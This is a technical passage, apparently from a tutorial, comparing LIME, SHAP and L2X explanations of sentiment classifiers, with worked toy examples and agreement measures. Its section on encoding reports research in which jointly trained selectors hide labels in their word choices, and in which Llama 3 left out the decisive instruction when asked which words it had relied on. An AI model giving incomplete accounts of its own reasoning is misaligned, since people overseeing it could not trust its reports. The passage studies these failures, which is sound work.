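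The other approximation concerns the choice of words. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, but a word is either in the selection or out of it, so a small adjustment usually changes nothing. The Gumbel-softmax trick replaces this hard choice with a nearly hard one. The selector gives each word i a score sᵢ, and L2X adds random noise Gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), where uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. It then calculates

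Cᵢ = exp((sᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((sⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ).

The values Cᵢ sum to 1, and the temperature τ controls how evenly they are spread. Chen and colleagues set τ to 0.1, where a word whose noisy score is 0.5 above another's gets 148 times the other's weight, compared with 1.6 times at a temperature of 1. One word usually gets almost all the weight, but the weights still change smoothly with the scores. L2X makes k such draws and keeps each word's highest value, Vᵢ, which gives a soft mask with at most about k words switched on.

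L2X multiplies each word's vector by its Vᵢ, passes the result to the predictor g, and trains both networks together to maximise

E[ Σ P(y | X) · log g(y | V ⊙ X) ].

The sum runs over the two sentiment classes, P(y | X) is the classifier's output for the full review, and V ⊙ X is the masked review. Training uses the classifier's output for each training review and needs no human labels or access to the classifier's internals.

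L2X explains a review using only the selector, without the noise and predictor used in training. The selector scores every word in one forward pass, and the k highest-scoring words are the explanation. Unlike LIME, a trained selector therefore always gives the same explanation for the same review.

### The IMDb configuration

Chen and colleagues used the following set-up to explain a convolutional classifier of film reviews in 2018.

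| Part | Configuration |
|---|---|
| Reviews | IMDb, cut or padded to 400 words |
| Classifier | word vectors of 50 numbers, 250 convolutional filters, max-pooling, a dense layer of 250 units; 90% accuracy |
| Words selected | k = 10 |
| Selector, shared part | word vectors, then 100 filters |
| Selector, local branch | two layers of 50 filters |
| Selector, global branch | max-pooling, then a dense layer of 100 units |
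| Selector, output | both branches combined by 50 filters, then one score per word |
| Predictor | word vectors, averaged, then a dense layer of 250 units |
| Training | RMSprop (a standard optimiser), step size 0.001, τ = 0.1 |

Every filter in the selector spans three words, except in the final layer. Together, the filters on the local route make each word's score depend on the four words on either side, so the score for "good" in "not very good" can reflect the "not". The global branch adds a summary of the whole review.

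The predictor is much cruder because it averages the word vectors, which discards their order and position. Even so, the original classifier made the same prediction from the ten selected words alone as from the full text on about 90% of reviews.

L2X can also select whole sentences instead of words. For a recurrent classifier, Chen and colleagues divided each review into 15 sentences and had L2X select one.

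### What the list leaves out

L2X's selections have no positive or negative signs, because L2X is trained only to select words from which the classifier's output can be recovered. If the classifier is 98% sure that a review is positive, selecting "boring" would usually make the estimate of that output worse, so training favours selecting praise. If the classifier is only 60% sure, praise alone would produce too high an estimate, and adding a complaint can improve it. The reader sees both kinds of word highlighted in the same way.

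The choice of k, which Chen and colleagues say can also be tuned, affects which words are selected as well as how many. A selector trained for ten words learns which ten work well together, and its top five may differ from the five it would pick if trained with k = 5. The k draws can also select the same word more than once. If one word receives 90% of the draws, ten draws cover about two different words on average, but the explanation still lists ten. The words at the bottom of such a list may have played almost no part in training.

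A more basic limitation is that L2X does not run the classifier when it explains a review. Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, warn that its selections may therefore reflect the text more than the model. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, give an example from IMDb. A reviewer disliked an Australian film of *Macbeth*, but the classifier called the review positive. L2X selected words from a phrase calling the film "a vacant effort", and the classifier predicted "negative" when given only L2X's selection. L2X had in effect explained the expected verdict instead of the classifier's actual one. LIME and SHAP are less prone to this error because they run the classifier on the review being explained.

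### The cost of training and explaining

Chen and colleagues timed the explainers on 10,000 samples from each of four artificial datasets, using one Nvidia Tesla K80 graphics processor. LIME and KernelSHAP were the slowest on all four. L2X explained the samples fastest, and it was still much faster than LIME and KernelSHAP even with its training time included.

These samples were short lists of numbers, and the gap should be larger for reviews. After training, L2X runs its selector once per review, while LIME by default runs the classifier 5,000 times. Even twenty training passes through IMDb's 25,000 training reviews would process only 500,000 texts, as many as LIME scores to explain 100 reviews. A training step takes several times as much computation as a simple run, so L2X probably starts to save time after a few hundred reviews. For a handful of reviews, LIME or SHAP is faster. L2X also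 needs retraining whenever the classifier changes.

### Encoding: selections as a code

The main danger with L2X is encoding, which can arise because the selector and the predictor are trained together. The selector receives the whole review, so it can infer the sentiment itself and signal it to the predictor through its choice of words, regardless of what those words mean.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues demonstrated this on images of handwritten digits in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021). They trained L2X to select a single pixel out of 784, and its predictor still identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, close to the 97.8% of a network that saw the whole image. The brightness of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits, but the selector had identified the digit itself and picked a pixel whose location encoded it for the predictor.

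Jethani and colleagues also prove that such a code can be the best solution to the training objective. If every input has a definite class and there are at least as many features as classes, a jointly trained method that penalises each selected feature will select at most one feature. L2X fixes k instead of using a penalty, but they show it has the same weakness when k is small. A sentiment classifier has only two classes, so the choice of one word among 400 is more than enough to encode its prediction.

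The fault lies in what the predictor learns. In the derivation of L2X, the predictor estimates the output from the selected words. In practice it only ever sees selections made by the selector, so it can also learn from the fact that the selector made them. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this into a definition. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that occur in practice,

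P(Y | x_S, the selector chose S) ≠ P(Y | x_S).

The predictor in the IMDb set-up receives the selected words without their positions, which rules out the trick used on the digits. The choice of words can still encode the label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a selector that picks a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. A predictor that averages word vectors could use this code to label every review correctly.

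Encoding can also be harder to spot, because the selected features may be relevant while the explanation omits what makes them relevant. Jethani and colleagues built artificial data in which the sign of one feature decided which of two formulas produced the label. That feature mattered for every sample, but L2X selected it in only 24%, 31% and 62% of samples on three versions of the task. The predictor could work without it because the choice of other features already revealed which formula applied.

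### REAL-X and the EVAL-X check

Jethani and colleagues propose a remedy, REAL-X, which trains the predictor on random selections. Each feature has a 50% chance of being kept, regardless of the selector, so the two networks cannot learn to encode the prediction in the choice of features. The selector then learns to choose features that help this predictor perform well. REAL-X also replaces the fixed k with a penalty for each selected feature, so the number selected can vary between inputs.

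Their check for encoding, EVAL-X, similarly trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked inputs and then gives it the explainer's selections. If the evaluator does much worse than the explainer's own predictor, the selections probably contain a code. Given the single pixels L2X selected, the evaluator identified 11.4% of digits, little better than guessing. It identified 86.7% from REAL-X's selections, which were larger.

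On chest X-rays, L2X's predictor detected an enlarged heart with 75.0% accuracy, but the evaluator reached only 54.0% from the same selections. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 X-rays and placed L2X last, with an average rank of 3.57, compared with 1.08 for REAL-X.

The digit result partly reflects how Jethani and colleagues set k. They used the smallest value that kept the predictor's accuracy within 5% of the full network's. If the selector encodes the label in its choice of features, the predictor can be accurate with very few of them, so this rule favours encoding. Tuning k for reviews by the predictor's accuracy carries the same risk.

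EVAL-X also needs adapting for text. If each word has a 50% chance of being masked during training, a 231-word review keeps about 115 words and practically never as few as ten. The evaluator would then score ten-word selections after training on much fuller texts. Masking more words during training would help.

The zeros that fill the gaps cause a related problem. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, argue that a predictor is hard to train well when a constant fills the gaps, and that a poor predictor does not ensure meaningful selections. They fill the gaps with several plausible values and average the predictions, which also makes it harder to tell from the filled input which features were selected. On images that paired a digit with an item of clothing, where only the digit mattered, their method made fewer selections in the clothing half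 than L2X's or REAL-X's way of filling gaps. They tested it on images and artificial data, not on text.

Liang and colleagues instead add a network trained to predict the output from the *unselected* words, and they train the selector to make that network fail. A selector that encoded the output by selecting commas would do badly, because the opposing network would still have all the informative words.

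### Later work on leakage

REAL-X and EVAL-X reduce encoding but do not eliminate it. Puli and colleagues prove that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score cannot encode. But an explainer limited to a few features may not reach that score, and then a selection that encodes can score higher than one that does not. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to a single feature on simulated data, it encoded for at least 80% of inputs.

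Their own check, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · I(Y; the selector chose S | x_S).

The penalty is the information that knowing which tokens are selected gives about the label, beyond what their values give. If α is large enough, every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one. In practice, estimating the penalty requires training more models, which can be wrong.

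Hsia and colleagues showed that a list of words can pass EVAL-X even when it was made without any information about which words the classifier used. They took only a BERT classifier's predicted label for each film review and selected the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. With ten such words, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier, and this drop was within the 10% they allowed. The words do express sentiment, which helps explain the high score.

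Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, set the strictest condition. The probability of a selection may depend only on the values of the selected features, not on the label or the unselected features. They find that no existing method meets it. L2X cannot, because its selector takes the entire review as input.

The condition is so demanding that, in the toy model, it rules out a selection that is correct by the standard of sufficiency. "Nice" is the minimal sufficient subset of "The movie was good, it was actually nice", but a selector can choose it only after checking that "very good" does not appear elsewhere. The choice therefore reveals something about the unselected words, which counts as leakage.

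Oosterhuis and colleagues' alternative, SUWR, reveals features in rounds and bases each choice only on what it has already revealed, so its first choice cannot depend on the input. This seems awkward for reviews, where the decisive word can be anywhere.

LIME and SHAP have no predictor to signal to, but a short list of their top words can mislead in a related way. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, point out that it can leave out evidence against the class it explains. They imagine a hospital note that says a patient "denies chest pain". If the explanation omits "denies", a 55% chance of readmission could look like 80%. Ranking words by the absolute size of their weights, as LIME's software does, makes such omissions less likely.

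### Evidence of encoding on sentiment text

Encoding does occur on sentiment text. The evidence is strong for a modified version of L2X and only suggestive for the original.

Bai and colleagues first showed on IMDb that a network can learn to mark a review's class with meaningless tokens, a code that nobody designed. They added four such tokens, "A" to "D", to every review and trained networks with an attention layer, which distributes weight over the input. The layer could attend only to these tokens and the review's first five words. In the version that sums the weighted word vectors, "A" received 68.0% of the attention in positive reviews and 0.1% in negative ones, where "B", "C" and "D" together received over 93%.

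Bai and colleagues then modified L2X by giving its selector the classifier's prediction as an extra input. The share of IMDb reviews on which the classifier's prediction from the selected words matched its original prediction fell from 89.2% to 48.8%, no better than guessing, even though the change addressed L2X's failure to consult the classifier. The selector often picked "and", or rare words that the system treats as a single unknown word. When they first trained the predictor on random selections and then froze it, the share rose to 97.1% with the same extra input. This is good evidence that the problem was training the selector and predictor together, rather than the extra input.

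The unmodified L2X also picked "a" and padding, the blanks that fill up short texts, more often on Yelp reviews than on IMDb, and Bai and colleagues suspect encoding there too. The original IMDb selections cannot be mainly an arbitrary code, because the classifier had never trained with the selector and could still usually reproduce its prediction from them. L2X could still be encoding in a subtler way, by leaving out words that determine how to read the others.

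Related methods have produced similar patterns on beer reviews. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) forced the jointly trained network of Lei and colleagues to make very short selections, and the network tended to pick colour words such as "yellow". Some colours may have come to stand for good ratings and others for bad ones. *FR* (2022) deliberately created such a code by pretraining a selector to select or skip the first token depending on the rating.

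A large language model can encode without joint training. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge short made-up reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow" and to select all the words it had relied on. Some reviews ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. Llama 3 usually selected the adjective that applied to the film, but in more than 70% of cases it left out the closing sentence that determined which adjective applied.

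## The three outputs on the same reviews

The toy film-review model is simple enough that we can work out by hand what LIME, SHAP and L2X should each return. It gives 0.9 to reviews that contain "very good". Among the rest, it gives 0.7 to those with "nice", 0.6 to those with "good" but not "nice", and 0 to those with neither word.

### One sentence worked through

"The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" scores 0.9. Only "very", "good" and "nice" can affect the score, so there are eight masked versions to consider.

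| Key words left | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 0.6 |
| nice | 0.7 |
| very, nice | 0.7 |
| good, nice | 0.7 |
| very, good | 0.9 |
| very, good, nice | 0.9 |

SHAP averages what each word adds over the six orders in which the three words can appear. A word comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third. In the remaining third it comes second, half the time after one of the other words and half the time after the other. "Good" adds 0.6 when it comes first, 0.9 after "very", nothing after "nice" and 0.2 after both. The three Shapley values are therefore

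good = ⅓ · 0.6 + ⅙ · 0.9 + ⅙ · 0 + ⅓ · 0.2 = 0.417

nice = ⅓ · 0.7 + ⅙ · 0.7 + ⅙ · 0.1 + ⅓ · 0 = 0.367

very = ⅓ · 0 + ⅙ · 0.3 + ⅙ · 0 + ⅓ · 0.2 = 0.117

They add up to 0.9, as they must. (Camburu and colleagues cut the last value to 0.116.)

A simplified LIME fits a linear model to the eight versions, counting them all equally. Each word's coefficient is then the average score of the four versions with the word minus the average of the four without it. For "good" this is 0.775 − 0.350 = 0.425, for "nice" 0.750 − 0.375 = 0.375, and for "very" 0.625 − 0.500 = 0.125. These coefficients add up to 0.925, slightly more than the full sentence's real score of 0.9. The fitted model predicts 1.025 for the full sentence and 0.1 for the empty version, whose real score is 0.

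Real LIME samples copies at random and gives more weight to those that keep more of the words. Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give the word weights it would converge to on this sentence with the default kernel and unlimited copies. The table also includes SHAP's partition explainer, assuming its tree splits off "nice" before separating "very" from "good".

| Procedure | good | nice | very | Sum |
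|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.417 | 0.367 | 0.117 | 0.900 |
| Partition explainer | 0.425 | 0.350 | 0.125 | 0.900 |
| Linear fit, all versions equal | 0.425 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.925 |
| LIME, default kernel | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.78 |

All four procedures rank the words in the same order, so a comparison of rankings alone would show perfect agreement. The default kernel narrows the gap between "nice" and "very" because it gives more weight to fuller copies. Those copies more often keep "very good" intact, and "nice" makes no difference when they do. A much narrower kernel would reverse the order of the two words, because only copies with one or two words missing would count. Deleting "very" lowers the score to 0.7, while deleting "nice" leaves it at 0.9.

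The minimal sufficient subset, "very" and "good", leaves out "nice", which ranks second in all four rows of the table.

L2X aims for a subset of this kind, but with a fixed size k. An ideal selector would keep the k words whose combined score is closest to that of the full review. With k = 1, it would pick "nice", whose score of 0.7 is the closest of any single word to the full review's 0.9. With k = 2, it would pick "very" and "good", so the best pair doesn't include the best single word. With k = 3, it would add any third word, because "nice", "movie" and "fact" all leave the score at 0.9.

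A real L2X selector cannot make this switch without retraining, because it takes the k words with the highest scores, so its top word is always in its top two. Its choice for this sentence would depend on the other reviews in its training set as well as the model's rules.

### Two kinds of correct answer

We know the toy model's rules completely, yet the additive weights and the minimal sufficient subset still differ on "nice". *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) concludes that a prediction can have two correct explanations. A *neighbourhood* explanation describes how much each word matters on average across altered versions of the review, while a *pointwise* explanation identifies the words the model used on the review as it stands. SHAP is meant to give neighbourhood explanations, as is LIME with a reasonably wide kernel, while L2X is meant to give pointwise ones.

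The difference comes from the original purpose of Shapley values, which was to divide winnings fairly. A player gets credit for what they would have added to any smaller team, even if the full team didn't need them.

A user needs a neighbourhood explanation to learn how much the score would change if the reviewer had chosen other words, and a pointwise explanation to learn which rule produced this score. In *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) leave the choice to users but argue that researchers should say which kind their explainer is meant to provide.

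The evidence about what people find natural is thin. Lundberg and Lee asked participants to divide a profit among three people who scored 5, 4 and 0, where the highest score determined the profit. All participants gave 3 to the first person, 2 to the second and nothing to the third, which are the Shapley values. A pointwise answer would give all 5 to the first. Camburu and colleagues object that Lundberg and Lee don't report how many people took part or what instructions they received. The task is also about fair pay, and people who think the second person deserves something may not want "nice" on a list of the words that led to a score of 0.9.

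Additive weights can be pointwise too, so this distinction does not quite match the one between weights and subsets. Integrated Gradients, an additive method, gradually moves all inputs from a baseline to their actual values and tracks how sensitive the output is to each one. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives the first number all the credit because it is the smaller one at every step, while Shapley values split the credit equally.

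Comparisons of explainers rarely mention any of this. Chen and colleagues tested L2X against LIME and SHAP on artificial data, where they knew which features determined the label. According to Camburu and colleagues, both kinds of explanation happen to name the same features on that data, so all the methods could be fairly scored against the same correct answers. The two kinds of explanation may not name the same features on real reviews.

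### Spare words and words that cancel

The two kinds of explanation select the same words when only a single word or phrase in a review affects the model's prediction. In "The movie was good", the word "good" gets the entire weight of 0.6 and is also the minimal sufficient subset. In "The movie was very good", the Shapley values are 0.75 for "good" and 0.15 for "very", and the subset is those two words.

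The outputs differ when a review contains more evidence than the model needs. In "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the word "good" is redundant for the toy model but still has a weight of 0.3, next to 0.4 for "nice". A different model that added these two numbers would give the same score and the same weights, but it would need both words to reach 0.7. The minimal sufficient subset differs between the two models, with one word for the toy model and two for the other.

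Camburu and colleagues explore further cases with a second set of rules for beer reviews. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral. "Amazing" scores 1, "good" and "refreshing" 0.6, "peculiar" −0.3, "bad" −0.6 and "horrible" −1. Each of these words counts towards the nearest mention of taste, smell or appearance. If several words of the same sign apply to one aspect, the strongest sets the score, and if the signs differ, the model adds their scores. One model returns the score for taste, another the score for smell, and a third the sum of all the aspects, limited to between −1 and 1.

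| Review | Model | Score | Shapley values | Minimal sufficient subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tastes good, refreshing." | taste | 0.6 | Tastes 0.40, good 0.10, refreshing 0.10 | Tastes, with either good or refreshing |
| "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste." | all aspects | 1 | amazing 0.52, good 0.40, bad −0.23, smell 0.15, appearance 0.12, taste 0.03 | amazing, appearance |
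| "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell." | smell | −0.3 | smell −0.29, Tastes 0.26, horrible −0.14, peculiar −0.13 | peculiar, smell |
| "Tastes amazing, peculiar smell." | smell | −0.3 | peculiar −0.27, smell −0.10, amazing 0.05, Tastes 0.02 | peculiar, smell |
| "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." | taste | 1 | Tastes 0.58, first amazing 0.42, second amazing 0.08, smell −0.08 | Tastes, with either amazing |

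The review "Tastes good, refreshing" has two minimal sufficient subsets, "good" and "refreshing", and L2X would return only one of them. Two L2X selectors could therefore choose different words without either being wrong. Shapley values treat the two words alike, which is fair, but they don't show that either word alone would have been enough.

In the second review, the good smell and the bad taste cancel exactly. The minimal sufficient subset omits both, so a reader can't tell from it that a complaint affected the model's output. The Shapley values include them, but 0.40 for "good" and −0.23 for "bad" don't look like an exact cancellation. They also make "smell" seem five times as important as "taste", although the model treats the two aspects identically. Neither explanation describes this prediction well alone. They do better together, because the subset shows that "amazing appearance"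 was enough and the Shapley values show that other words pushed the prediction in both directions.

The last three reviews show how masking can distort an explanation. In "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", the smell model ignores the beer's taste. But if an explainer masks "Tastes", the smell becomes the nearest aspect to "horrible", and the score drops from −0.3 to −1. "Tastes" therefore seems to raise the score and gets a weight of 0.26, twice the size of the weight for "peculiar". Replacing "horrible" with "amazing" doesn't change the smell or its score, but the weight of "Tastes" falls to 0.02. SHAP's top two words for the first version would be "smell" and "Tastes", but an ideal selector would choose "peculiar" and "smell".

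Sufficient subsets can mislead in the same way. In the final review, the second "amazing" describes the smell, but if "smell" and the first "amazing" are removed, it counts towards the taste and is enough for a score of 1. "Tastes" and the second "amazing" therefore pass the test for a minimal sufficient subset, even though they did not produce the review's score. The Shapley values are more accurate here, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second. LIME could not make this distinction by default, because it deletes both occurrences together.

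Nobody has shown how often such cases arise in a trained network. Camburu and colleagues argue that they probably do, since networks are known to base some predictions on simple combinations of words. Long reviews are probably affected more than single sentences, because a reviewer who likes a film usually says so more than once, which gives the classifier more evidence than it needs.

### Two beer reviews

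Camburu and colleagues also published each explainer's top five tokens for real beer reviews, one for a network that rates a beer's appearance and another for a network that rates its aroma. They used 10,000 masked copies of each review for LIME and KernelSHAP. For L2X, they set k to the average number of words that human annotators had marked for each aspect, which was 23 for appearance and 18 for aroma. L2X's top five tokens are therefore only a small part of its selection.

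The appearance review is about a dark yellow beer with "a lot of head in the beginning which laces well".

| Rank | LIME | SHAP | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laces | fizzy | laces |
| 2 | yellow | laces | brown |
| 3 | lot | head | lot |
| 4 | dark | nice | whatsover |
| 5 | of | yellow | nice |

Only "laces" is on all three lists. Each pair of explainers shares one more word: "yellow" for LIME and SHAP, "lot" for LIME and L2X, and "nice" for SHAP and L2X. Each pair therefore has two of five tokens in common, while two random lists of five from this review of about a hundred tokens would usually have none. The overlap clearly comes from something in the network or the text.

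LIME, SHAP and L2X agree on "laces", but the network did not use that word. Like the palate model, this network predicts only from words that it selects. It did not select "laces", as Camburu points out, but "fizzy" and "nice" both clearly mattered. SHAP ranked "fizzy" first but put "laces" above "nice". L2X ranked "nice" fifth, and LIME's top five included neither "fizzy" nor "nice".

A human reader would probably have made the same mistake. Beer drinkers look for lacing, whereas "nice" and L2X's second choice, "brown", come from the phrase "nice brown 'grolsch' like bottle" and describe the packaging. The misspelt "whatsover" comes from a complaint about mouthfeel.

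Selecting "laces" may be justified for LIME and SHAP. When "fizzy" and "nice" were masked, the network may well have relied on "laces" instead, and a neighbourhood explanation should then give the word some weight. Nobody has checked whether this happened. The same justification would not apply to L2X, which is supposed to find the words that mattered in the full review.

The aroma review is longer and describes a very dark, malty beer with hints of toast and cherry.

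| Rank | LIME | SHAP | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | and | aroma | aroma |
| 2 | maltiness | aroma | rich |
| 3 | , | rich | little |
| 4 | flavour | some | which |
| 5 | malt | , | . |

LIME and L2X have no tokens in common here, and LIME and SHAP share only a comma. SHAP and L2X share "aroma" and "rich", and this time the shared words are ones the network used. It selected both occurrences of "aroma", and "rich" clearly affected the rating. LIME ranked "and" and "flavour" above "rich", although neither influenced the prediction.

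Punctuation and words like "and", "some" and "which" fill six of the fifteen places. Some may be there only because each list must have five entries, even if the network relied on only two or three words. That would not explain why LIME ranked "and" first. Part of the reason may be that LIME, by default, treats all occurrences of a word as one feature. If Camburu and colleagues kept that default, the weights for "and" and the comma each combine the effects of several tokens across the review, while the weight for "rich" combines only two.

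Repeated words also make it unclear what counts as agreement. The review contains "aroma" twice, and SHAP weighted and listed each occurrence separately, so its top five contain only four different tokens. The comma it shares with LIME may be a single comma in SHAP's case and all of them in LIME's. The lists do not show which "rich" SHAP and L2X chose, so the two explainers could have selected different occurrences. Comparing positions in the text could therefore show less overlap than comparing words.

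These two reviews are illustrations, and Camburu and colleagues ran each explainer only once. Still, the examples show that overlap can vary a lot between reviews, even with the same type of network and the same settings.

### Recent examples from transformers

Published examples on newer classifiers tend to include LIME or SHAP but not L2X. For several negative film reviews, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) gives the top token from LIME and from a method based on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens. In a review containing the sentence "If so, then God bless Steve Hawkes.", LIME's top token was "then" and the other method's was "bless". In a review with the line "Rating: 4/10", LIME chose "vampire" and the other method chose "10". The choice of "10" is more plausible because a low rating is an obvious reason to call a review negative, but LIME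 could still be right if the classifier learned something odd about vampire films.

Common words also appear in SHAP's output for transformers. *Integration of Explainable AI Techniques with Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) applies SHAP to a sentence that a BERT classifier classified as positive. "Romantic" counted towards that classification, as one might expect, but so did "neither" and the name "parker". "But", "they" and "bring" counted against it.

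BERT also split "quirky" into "qui" and "rky", and each piece received its own weight. LIME works with whole words by default, so it would have given "quirky" one weight. Comparing the two requires combining the weights of the pieces. SHAP's weights are additive, so they can be summed. L2X's scores are not, so there is no obvious way to combine them, and summing them would favour words that the tokenizer happens to split.

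LIME and SHAP can also agree well on transformers. *PLEX* (2025) shows the word weights from both methods, and from two faster variants, for five sentences given to classifiers of emotion, depression and fake news. The methods agreed on most of the words. None of the sentences is a review. The agreement is unsurprising if each sentence contained only one or two telling words, since different explainers should then pick the same ones.

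The SHAP weights that Kancharla found noisy on DistilBERT also varied between runs, so some of the disagreement between a LIME list and a SHAP list could also appear between two SHAP lists for the same review.

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to fill the gaps left by masking with fluent wording, to avoid unnatural fragments such as "movie bad" for "The movie was bad". The other words stay the same. Half of the new sentences should keep the original verdict and half should reverse it. Twenty sentences are enough for one explanation, whereas LIME usually uses 5,000 copies.

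They tested this on a BERT classifier and 50 sentences from SST-2, and measured how well each method's ranking separated the words that annotators had marked as important from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.681, about a third higher than ordinary LIME, which therefore scored roughly 0.51, barely above chance.

This is a test of plausibility, and the new method has an advantage because it masks strong sentiment words more often and gives the language model a target label. Its weights also measure something different from LIME's. LIME deletes "bad" to see how the classifier's output changes without the word, while the new method replaces it with "great" to see how the output changes when the opinion is reversed. Both are neighbourhood explanations, but the neighbourhoods are so different that the two methods could rank the same words differently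 and both be right.

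## Measuring agreement over a whole dataset

Two beer reviews are too few to show how much LIME, SHAP and L2X usually agree. To find out, researchers run explainers on hundreds of texts, compare the outputs for each text and average the results. Published averages for LIME and SHAP range from strong agreement to almost none, depending on the classifier, the version of SHAP and the measure of overlap.

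### Making the outputs comparable

A comparison takes six steps:

1. Give every explainer the same classifier and the same output to explain, such as the logit for "positive".
2. Merge word pieces into words.
3. Decide whether repeated words count once or separately.
4. Decide how to treat positive and negative weights.
5. Choose k, the number of top words to compare.
6. Compute the overlap for each review, average it over the dataset, and do the same for random lists of words.

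Measuring agreement between two methods first requires that both explain the same model output, which is easy to get wrong. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, ran LIME and SHAP on several review classifiers. One of these, a linear support vector machine, returned only a class label, so they gave LIME a probability of 0.999 for one class and 0.001 for the other. SHAP's linear explainer instead uses the continuous score behind the label. Some of the difference between the two token lists for this classifier therefore probably comes from the different scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that disagreement between two methods is informative only if they also replace removed features in the same way and measure from the same baseline.

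In the second step, Lai and colleagues add up the values of a word's pieces. If a piece straddles two words, they divide its value according to how many of its characters fall in each. Adding values this way works for additive weights but, as noted earlier, not for L2X's scores.

Repeated words can change the measured agreement considerably. On the aroma review, the SHAP and L2X lists share two of seven distinct words. Counted by position, the lists share two of eight if both methods chose the same occurrence of "rich", and only one of nine otherwise. Counting positions works better for classifiers that use word order, provided that LIME also weights each occurrence separately.

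Most studies rank LIME's and SHAP's words by the absolute size of their weights, so a strongly negative word can be selected in a favourable review. L2X doesn't show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction, but it tends to select words that support it. It is therefore worth comparing L2X with LIME and SHAP twice, once using all their words and once using only those that support the prediction.

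There is no standard k. Lai and colleagues used up to ten words for Yelp reviews and up to five for single sentences. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, let k vary by keeping each token whose weight is higher than both its neighbours' weights and above the average for the text. For L2X, k should be the number of words the selector learned to choose.

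### Four measures of agreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists when they would say two explanations disagree. Twenty-one counted different top features as disagreement, 19 counted opposite signs and 18 counted a different order. All but one thought the weights were not comparable, because LIME's are regression coefficients and SHAP's are Shapley values.

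If A and B are the sets of top k words from two explainers, three simple measures are

Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

feature agreement = |A ∩ B| / k

rank agreement = (number of words with the same rank in both lists) / k.

Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists, while feature agreement divides it by the length of one list. For lists of equal length, a feature agreement of F means a Jaccard similarity of F / (2 − F). Krishna and colleagues also define sign agreement, which counts a shared word only if its weight has the same sign in both explanations.

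The top-five lists for the appearance review give these values:

| Pair | Shared words | Jaccard similarity | Feature agreement | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and SHAP | laces, yellow | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LIME and L2X | laces, lot | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| SHAP and L2X | laces, nice | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 |

Rank agreement is strict because it counts a word only when both explainers give it the same rank. SHAP ranks "laces" second and "nice" fourth, while L2X ranks them first and fifth, so the two explainers score zero. Adding a new word to the top of one of two identical lists moves every other word in that list down a place, and rank agreement falls from 1 to 0.

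Kendall's tau compares complete rankings instead of short lists. It takes every pair of words in a review and checks whether both explainers put them in the same order. With n words, C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. In the toy review that scores 0.9, a very narrow LIME kernel would swap "nice" and "very". Two of the three pairs formed by "good", "nice" and "very" would keep their order and one would change, so τ would be 0.33.

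Tau requires a weight for every word. If LIME reports only ten words, or KernelSHAP keeps its default selection of ten, all the others are tied at zero. L2X scores every word, but it is trained only to choose the top k, so the order of the words below those means little, and overlap at k is the more suitable measure.

### How much overlap chance produces

Two random lists of k words from a text of n words have an expected feature agreement of k/n. The appearance review has about a hundred words, so two random five-word lists would have an expected agreement of about 0.05 and would share two or more words only about 2% of the time.

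The observed 0.4 would be much less impressive on SST. With five words from a 20-word sentence, chance alone gives 0.25. One way to adjust for this is to compute

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0.37 for the beer review and 0.20 for the SST sentence. Without such a correction, agreement tends to look better on short texts and for large k. For rank agreement, the chance level is only 1/n, whatever the value of k.

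### Top words on Yelp and SST

Lai and colleagues calculated Jaccard similarities on SST sentences and 12,000 Yelp reviews, a fifth of which were held out for testing. Their classifiers were a linear support vector machine, XGBoost (a collection of decision trees), a recurrent network with attention, and BERT. Besides LIME and SHAP, they used each classifier's "built-in" measure of importance, such as the linear model's coefficients or the networks' attention weights. They used a different SHAP procedure for each type of classifier, with a version of Deep-SHAP for the networks.

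Which pair of methods was closest depended on the classifier and the dataset. This contradicted the paper's hypothesis that LIME and SHAP would be closer to each other than to the built-in measures because both are additive. LIME and SHAP were especially far apart on the recurrent network. Overlap between methods was generally lower on the two neural networks than on the simpler classifiers, though nearly always above chance.

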